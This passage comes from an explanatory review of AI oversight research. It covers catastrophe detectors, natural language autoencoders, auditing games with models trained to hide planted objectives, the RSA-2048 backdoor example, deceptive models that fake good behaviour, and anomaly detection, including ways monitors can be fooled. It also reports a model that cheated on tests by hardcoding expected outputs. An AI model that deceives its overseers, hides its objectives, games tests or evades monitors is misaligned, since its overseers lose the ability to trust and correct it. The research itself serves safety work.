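The definition is the hardest of the three to get right, because an algorithm can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe until someone has specified what counts as one. ARC suggests using a *catastrophe detector*, such as a group of AI systems that carefully investigates each output and labels it catastrophic or not. It acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. The estimator might then correctly predict that the detector will almost never label an output catastrophic. This is the vault problem again,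 with the detector in place of the people watching the camera. ARC hopes to solve it by flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason.

### Measuring understanding by prediction

People can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't, so researchers test understanding by asking for predictions. *Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *forward simulation*, the person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. The usual measure is

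gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. A participant might learn how a model answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer about a sports car, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Participants were told to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was right. They judged 50 questions with seven variations each.

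Explanations made both people and AI judges more accurate. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without help. Reasoning written before the answer and justifications written after it helped about equally. A justification written after the answer can't have helped to produce it, so an explanation can be useful for prediction without describing how the model reached its answer. Conversely, an explanation as long as the weights could be perfectly faithful but useless to a person trying to make a prediction.

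AI judges are cheaper than people, but they can score well without using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a test in which an AI judge studies examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's decisions on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more kinds of explanation. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a judge that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, judges that knew only the task and the class names scored over 70%, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes.

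Explanations added only a little to this for most of the judges. In one task, the judge predicted whether the classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method explained "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed academic words such as "professor" as signs against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with each method.

Renaming the classes "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on is meant to keep the judge from simply doing the task. With the classes renamed, Poché and colleagues got the best scores from an explanation that only revealed which class was which and contained nothing about how the classifier works. ARC had to close a similar loophole in its matching sampling principle.

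### Putting activations into words

An overseer might learn more from a model's internals than from what the model writes about itself. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of a model, one that turns activations into text and one that turns the text back into activations. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

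The researchers tested some of these texts by intervening on the model's activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text for one activation indicated a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

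The texts also contain false statements. One mentioned a white jacket that was not in the input. Claims about the input are easy to check, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the texts for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training criterion because rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's catalogue number likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. They apply this objection to texts in which the model seems to suspect a test. Such texts become more common when researchers make a prompt look more like a test, but they would also become more common if the activation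 represented only how artificial the prompt looked.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence against another worry, that an NLA may just restate the input. It used twelve models that hinted at secret words, like the one Cywiński and colleagues trained. Models with different secrets received identical messages, and the NLA texts still contained the right secret word at 14–27% of positions.

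*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLA texts help with audit-like tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essay, so its activations contained knowledge that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the essay and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. An overseer more capable than the model may therefore gain little from examining its internals, but the hard cases for oversight are those where the model is more capable than the overseer.

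Their results also support Šekrst and Geld's objection. The rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals during training, but after the first 100 steps the texts became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and about a book's period.

A further test concerned why the model had made a mistake. In 30 multiple-choice questions, a black square marked the right answer, and in the next question it marked a wrong one. When the model got that question wrong, an AI judge used the NLA text to decide whether the square had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model *would have done* otherwise.

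A larger study with more natural examples also found no benefit. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and investigated the causes by editing the prompts. For example, a model misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

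They then gave AI predictors a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions. The tools often described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For edits that did substantially change the behaviour, the NLA texts explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

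The predictors could read activations but not change them, since an intervention would come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. Karvonen and colleagues point out that finding the connection may require the weights or circuits as well as the activations. Causal abstraction, compact proofs and mechanistic estimates all use that extra information, so the result isn't evidence against them.

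The same experiments can serve as training data. Models trained on the outcomes became much better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, but other models trained on the same data did equally well. The improvement seems to have come from the data, not from any special access a model has to itself. Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak AI judges predict behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

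### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Unlike in the vault problem, the researchers know the right answer.

Several later studies have used one such model, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. Investigators have to discover that the model has learned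 that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. AI investigators later found it too, but their success depended on the training data. A sparse autoencoder helped only if it had been trained on the documents about the invented study, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

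NLAs did better in this respect. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, an AI investigator with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The NLA began as a copy of the investigated model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. An NLA that read a later layer never mentioned reward models. When investigators could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with a plain text search, and adding the NLA didn't help.

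*AuditBench* is broader, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another AI system to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools didn't use the model's internals. For tools that did, the effect depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. The table gives the average change in the success rate, in percentage points, for five tools that use internals.

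| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained on answers that don't confess | Also trained against answers that do |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations demonstrating it | about 0 | −3.8 |

A tool can lower the success rate by giving the investigator false leads. One of the five tools was meant to make the model more honest, but it often produced false confessions of misconduct, and the success rate with it fell to 22.3%.

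Some of the planted behaviours may also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

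A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. An investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word or an Oxford study. The random-number example had no such concept, because the names that caused the mistake were in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this difference explains why tools that do well in auditing games gave no benefit in their study.

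They also looked at four published cases in which an NLA had helped explain natural behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Passing an audit without knowing what the model knows

An audit is a much weaker test than Christiano's requirement that the overseer's beliefs dominate the model's. Suppose an *AuditBench* investigator is sure that exactly one of its ten guesses is right but has no idea which. If the right guess is a secret preference for Russia, the investigator passes, even though it gives that guess a probability of only 10%. An onlooker who learned that the model knew it had this preference would be nearly certain of it, and would rely on the model's belief rather than the investigator's. So the investigator doesn't dominate the model even on the one question the audit tests. Dominance also covers every other question,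 including those about behaviour that nobody planted.

Failed audits are more informative than successful ones, because they can show that an overseer falls short. Many *AuditBench* models readily confessed to their behaviour before the researchers trained them not to, so it is reasonable to say they had beliefs about it. Even with the best tool, the investigator missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. In many of those runs, the model presumably knew something relevant that the investigator didn't, although in others the behaviour may have been too weak to find.

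Success also gives little evidence about causal structure. An investigator who chats with a model and finds that it flatters users has learned nothing about the steps that produce the flattery, and so has no explanation that is faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

Someone could test ARC's approach on the same models by using a mechanistic estimator to estimate how often a model shows its planted behaviour, then comparing the estimate with the measured rate. But they would have to know which behaviour to look for, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigators a strong clue by showing features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but they asked general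 questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Even a perfect estimator wouldn't have helped them, because they never thought to ask whether the model cheated on tests.

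## Checking a single property instead of the whole computation

Wei Dai asked Christiano whether an overseer needs to match a model's knowledge. Dai suggested that the overseer might only need to understand the model well enough to be sure that it isn't doing anything malign, which might be a lot easier. Christiano answered that the overseer has to know which facts the model "knows". This requirement doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is malign, but it is still narrower than fully understanding what the model does.

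Christiano's example was linear regression. Suppose you have the prices of 10,000 houses and each house's floor area, age and distance from the city centre. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of those last three numbers that best fits the prices. Christiano thinks it probably doesn't use any knowledge that you lack. You have the same data and you know how the procedure chose the weights, so you have as much reason as anyone to trust the formula, even if you can't explain why the weight on age came out as it did. Yet running the regression is far easier than designing a good formula by hand.

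Dai also worried about a program that gives true answers only in the cases he can check. Christiano replied that such a program would probably not be catastrophic unless it also worked to make the system go wrong. A check for only that kind of danger could ignore most of what a model knows.

### A model that waits for a number to be factored

An overseer who has all the information the model has during training can still be surprised by its behaviour later. In an example that Christiano calls silly, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of the huge number RSA-2048, and then acts against its developers. The model can recognise the factors with a single multiplication, but nobody can produce them in advance. They never appear in training, so all of the model's actions there are good and the overseer is right to give them high scores. The rule that triggers the bad behaviour never affects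 the score, so gradient descent gets no signal to remove it.

Ascription universality doesn't solve this problem. The rule can remain unused in the weights until the model sees the factors, so the model may not yet have any belief about what it will do then.

*Adversarial training* is a common remedy for rare failures. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave well on them. Here the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find such an input. Christiano proposes letting it submit a description instead, called a *pseudo-input*, such as "the model sees that RSA-2048 has been factored". Nobody can run the model on a description, so the overseer must work out from the model's internals how it would behave.

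The adversary can't be allowed to submit any description it likes. For example, no model could behave acceptably in "a situation in which the model kills everyone". The permitted descriptions have to cover every real danger without making the test impossible to pass.

### A property that would rule out deception

Hubinger develops this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He worries that a model could learn what its developers reward and behave well only so that training leaves it unchanged. Rewarding good behaviour would then not be enough to make the model *acceptable*, meaning roughly that it never does anything catastrophic, even in situations unlike those in training. He therefore looks for a property that is easy to train for and verify, and that makes a model acceptable if it also performs well in training.

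One property an overseer could check is *myopia*, which roughly means caring only about the current step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to the answer that HCH, an idealised tree of human consultants, would give, rather than for the output's consequences. A model that behaves well now in order to do something else later must care about what happens later, so a truly myopic model has no motive for this kind of deception.

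Such a property could be easier to check than full understanding for several reasons:

- It concerns how the model chooses its outputs, so an overseer could verify it by inspecting the model. Someone who looks only at behaviour would have to test every input to be sure that the model never misbehaves.
- The overseer doesn't have to find a deceptive plan, which a model might hide. It is enough to establish that the model doesn't choose outputs for their later effects.
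- The overseer can reject any model that it is unsure about, and developers can retrain that model to be more transparent. So the overseer has to recognise some safe models, but doesn't have to understand every model that training could produce.

Hubinger wants an assisted overseer, a person with access to an earlier version of the model, to make this check repeatedly during training, because a model that has already become deceptive might start to hide its deception. If a check fails, developers can search for the last version that passes and retrain from there. With 1,000 saved versions, they could find it in about ten checks by halving the range each time, if every version after the first failure also fails. Alternatively, they can train the model directly to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

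This plan assumes that training changes models gradually, so that some earlier version can always oversee the current one. A commenter doubted that future training methods would work this way, and pointed out that even a crude training process could eventually find every weakness in the overseer if it had enough computing power. Hubinger was more optimistic, but said that what the overseer would look for was a very open question.

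Even a myopic system might be dangerous. One critic argued that a system optimizing only for the next second would use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if this helped it in the second half. The objection is weaker against a model whose only goal is to match a fixed standard, but then the standard has to be safe.

Hubinger accepts that myopia could make some AI systems much less capable, but he thinks it helps in amplification, where a model learns to predict the answers of a person who consults it. A non-myopic model might give the person a blank reply, because the person's answer would then be easier to predict. He also warns that a capable model might only pretend to be myopic, so good behaviour in training isn't evidence of myopia.

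Myopia wouldn't exclude every version of the RSA-2048 model either. It removes a motive for planning a betrayal, but a myopic model could follow the same rule without planning anything if someone planted the rule through the training data. Hubinger argues for the proposal but reports no test of a myopia check on a real network.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

*Low probability estimation* asks how likely a model is to do something terrible, without requiring anyone to find an input that makes it do so. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

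Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for an input x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. Tiny probabilities can matter because people may run a model far more often in use than in training. A failure with a probability of one in a billion would happen about once a day in a system that answers a billion questions a day. Distribution shift can also make a rare input common, especially if an attacker chooses the inputs.

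The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a simple example to show how structure could help. Suppose we look inside the catastrophe detector and find that it returns 1 only if an output meets three separate tests, each of which is met once in a million cases. Suppose we also understand the model and the inputs well enough to know that the three results are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

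10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

We would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this by sampling whole outputs. We can instead use the structure to estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. Knowing more about how each test works might reduce the number further.

The saving depends heavily on the three tests being independent. If any input that meets one test always meets the other two, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The 3 million samples might not reveal this mistake if we look at only one test at a time. The overseer therefore needs a good explanation of how the tests are related.

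ARC wants to use such estimates in adversarial training. One process would search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophe more likely, and another would adjust the model to make catastrophe less likely. This is less demanding than ordinary adversarial training because the search only has to find a distribution that contains a dangerous input.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Developers could feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but it might detect another error, such as an implausible president. They could instead pick the president's name and other uncertain details at random, in the hope that some combination would pass the model's checks. An estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and detect that the model would misbehave if all three fired together,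 even if nobody knew what would make each neuron fire.

The RSA-2048 model is harder to catch. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the two factors. Matolcsi points out that even a perfect estimator would give an astronomically small probability of catastrophe on any distribution developers are likely to build, and that training against so small a number would have no effect distinguishable from noise.

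Hilton suggests that developers could define a distribution without being able to produce examples from it, such as all inputs that a certain hash function maps to a long string of zeros. They could similarly ask about inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. But, as with pseudo-inputs, someone would have to think of the trigger or find it by searching.

### Rare words in small language models

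In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. As an easily defined stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token chosen independently.

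For every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran more than 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one example of any of these tokens.

Two of the estimators used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only if the first two tokens each have a certain value, and each value has a chance of one in 1,000, so the true probability is one in a million. If we instead draw inputs with a chance of one half for each value, a quarter of the runs output "tree". We then weight each of these runs by (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and a quarter of this is one in a million.

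One version changed the probabilities at each position separately. The other moved through the possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, which let it find combinations of tokens that matter together.

A third estimator, *quadratic logit decomposition*, used the activations just before the output. It split each run's activations into two parts that were uncorrelated across the runs, then combined every first part with every second part. This treats the two parts as independent, a simple use of ARC's presumption of independence. 65,536 runs can yield about 4.3 billion artificial examples this way, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one. A fourth estimator fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

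Both kinds of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely more accurate than always guessing the same number. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the one that changes each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that moves through combinations worked better on the larger ones.

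Matolcsi called this a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda, since the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than methods that search for inputs. Wu and Hilton answer that search must fail in some cases. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can treat the hash as random and estimate that the chance of getting it is one in 2²⁵⁶. They also note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training. An estimator that uses activations, however, could offer a new way to make rare failures less likely.

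### How the scoring changed the winner

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, while one ten times too high scores about 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity. Some methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

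Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an overseer wouldn't have those true probabilities, since the overseer is trying to estimate them. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

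Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a one in a billion chance can be split into nine successive stages, each with a one in ten chance. The estimator starts with typical activations, keeps the ones that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. It then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the rare event's probability.

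When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this estimator was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

An overseer worried about a catastrophe may prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, although such an estimator may also raise alarms about harmless models. Parulekar and Liu's estimator was sometimes far too low, most visibly on random hexadecimal text. They traced this to the estimator's assumed distribution of activations, which does not match how often extreme values occur.

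These results make estimators that use activations look more promising than they did in 2024. But the events whose probabilities they estimate are still very unlike a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world. They suggest using another model to define such events, for instance by asking GPT-4 whether some code contains a bug.

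Angell and colleagues, whose work Parulekar and Liu describe, come closer to this. They estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question by sampling from a version steered towards unsafe answers, then correcting for the steering. This takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model, but it is still a form of importance sampling. Mechanistic estimates have beaten sampling on rare outputs in wide random networks, but so far not in trained language models.

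### An output that looks good for an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to catch bad behaviour that nobody has defined. Filan (2023) introduces the idea, in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, as a way to notice such behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the diamond in the vault. The method would have three steps:

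1. Collect trusted cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
2. Find an explanation of why the cameras show it in those cases.
3. In each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for what the cameras show, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

If the AI system replaces the diamond with a picture, the cameras still show a diamond, but the usual explanation no longer applies.

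Experiments so far have used a cruder version that looks for unusual activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. A detector then learned what is normal from Alice's easy questions alone, and had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. For each question, it turned readings from all the model's layers into a list of numbers, x, and calculated the *Mahalanobis distance*

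√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average list for the trusted cases, and Σ describes how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. For a single number with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a reading of 16 is at distance 3. A case is more suspicious when its distance is larger.

A detector could do well on this test by noticing that the prompt doesn't contain the name Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The detectors learned from easy questions with four Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with different names for both characters. On all but one task, the extra names made detection harder or at least no easier, which suggests that the original detectors relied partly on the name.

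Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on two language models. The table gives the average score across detectors for some of the tasks. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more suspicious than a random Alice-like one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
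| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every task and model. On the population and sentiment tasks, the detectors did little better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to follow the faulty rule. Some of the failures on other tasks happened because Llama hadn't properly learned the rule. The population questions were unintentionally flawed because the right answers were very different for easy and hard questions, but an overseer could meet similar shifts in real use.

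Among detectors that had seen only trusted cases, the best averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also study the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 and 0.79. Johnston and colleagues liken this second setting to one where developers can collect bad behaviour as it happens and improve the detector afterwards. To stop a catastrophe the first time, an overseer would need a detector that works from trusted cases alone.

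A detector that scores 0.85 can still raise many false alarms. If the suspicion scores for normal and abnormal cases followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this score that caught 90% of abnormal cases would also flag about 43% of normal ones. If only one case in 10,000 were abnormal, it would raise nearly 5,000 false alarms for each true one. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be effective when the stakes are low, but probably need further advances for use when they are high.

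### Harmless novelty and usual reasons

A better detector would still have to decide which differences matter. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends nanobots to take the diamond, and an AI system that builds its own nanobots to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for any reason seen in the trusted cases. Defining "the usual reason" to include this defence but exclude tampering with the cameras is hard. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations.

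ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that partial tampering tends to produce inconsistent measurements. Suppose two cameras are watching a diamond in a vault, and the AI system carries out only some of its actions. If it had been protecting the diamond, both cameras might show an empty vault, but they would agree. If it had been tampering with the cameras, one might show the diamond and the other an empty vault.

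This test can miss tampering, and it can also flag an honest system. If an AI system hires people to tamper with both cameras, leaving out some of its own actions might never make the cameras disagree. If a robber attacks the cameras while the AI system defends them, leaving out half of the defence makes one camera fail, and the honest system looks guilty. ARC acknowledges this second problem and had no solution when Matolcsi described it in 2025. Fifty actions also have about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to try them all, though Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably deal with that.

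He also has doubts about models that only pretend to be safe. Such a model might behave well in training to gain power and later attack its developers to gain power, so in one sense it always acts for its usual reason. A detector would need a narrower idea of "reason" to notice the change, which could bring back the false alarms about new but harmless situations.

ARC has also studied an easier version with an exact definition of an anomaly. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one do the same task, and an anomaly is any input on which their answers would differ. The detector has to find these inputs without running the slow model. Even in this version, Matolcsi doubts that anyone could explain why the two models usually agree. For example, a fast chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation may often pick the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's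 activations to steps of the search.

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection "into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. The matching sampling principle is also partly informal, but researchers can at least test it by comparing an estimate with the true value. They don't yet have a precise statement about anomaly detection to test.

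### What the overseer has to specify first

Each approach requires the overseer to get something right before the check begins.

| Approach | What someone must specify | What a poor specification could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the model's knowledge | Which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable | The model uses a fact that doesn't count as one of its beliefs |
| Checking for myopia | A precise property, and an argument that models with it are safe | A dangerous model has the property |
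| Low probability estimation | A distribution of inputs and a definition of catastrophe | The estimate is accurate but leaves out the real danger |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | A set of trusted cases, and how different a reason may be | Harmless events set off alarms, or tampering passes as normal |

For the agent that defends a computer system, low probability estimation needs the most detailed specification. Somebody has to describe the messages the agent might receive and write a program that recognises a disastrous command. The overseer then gets an estimate of the probability of such a command, which developers can try to lower, and researchers can already test the estimators on simpler events. With anomaly detection, the overseer could start from records of days on which nothing seemed to go wrong. But if the agent had let an attacker in on one of those days, the detector would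 learn to treat this as normal.

Checking for myopia requires no list of disasters or trusted days, but it relies on the argument that a myopic agent would be safe. An overseer who accepts a faulty argument may get no warning from the check. Matching the model's knowledge requires the least foresight about harm, because the overseer would learn about a back door if the agent knew about it, even if nobody had thought to ask. It is also much harder to achieve for the same reason.

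The narrower approaches may depend on each other in practice. ARC had hoped to use anomaly detection to notice when a model fools the catastrophe detector, but Winer now lists anomaly detection as optional in ARC's plan. If it stays undefined, ARC will need another way to specify a catastrophe so that a clever model can't disguise it. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.
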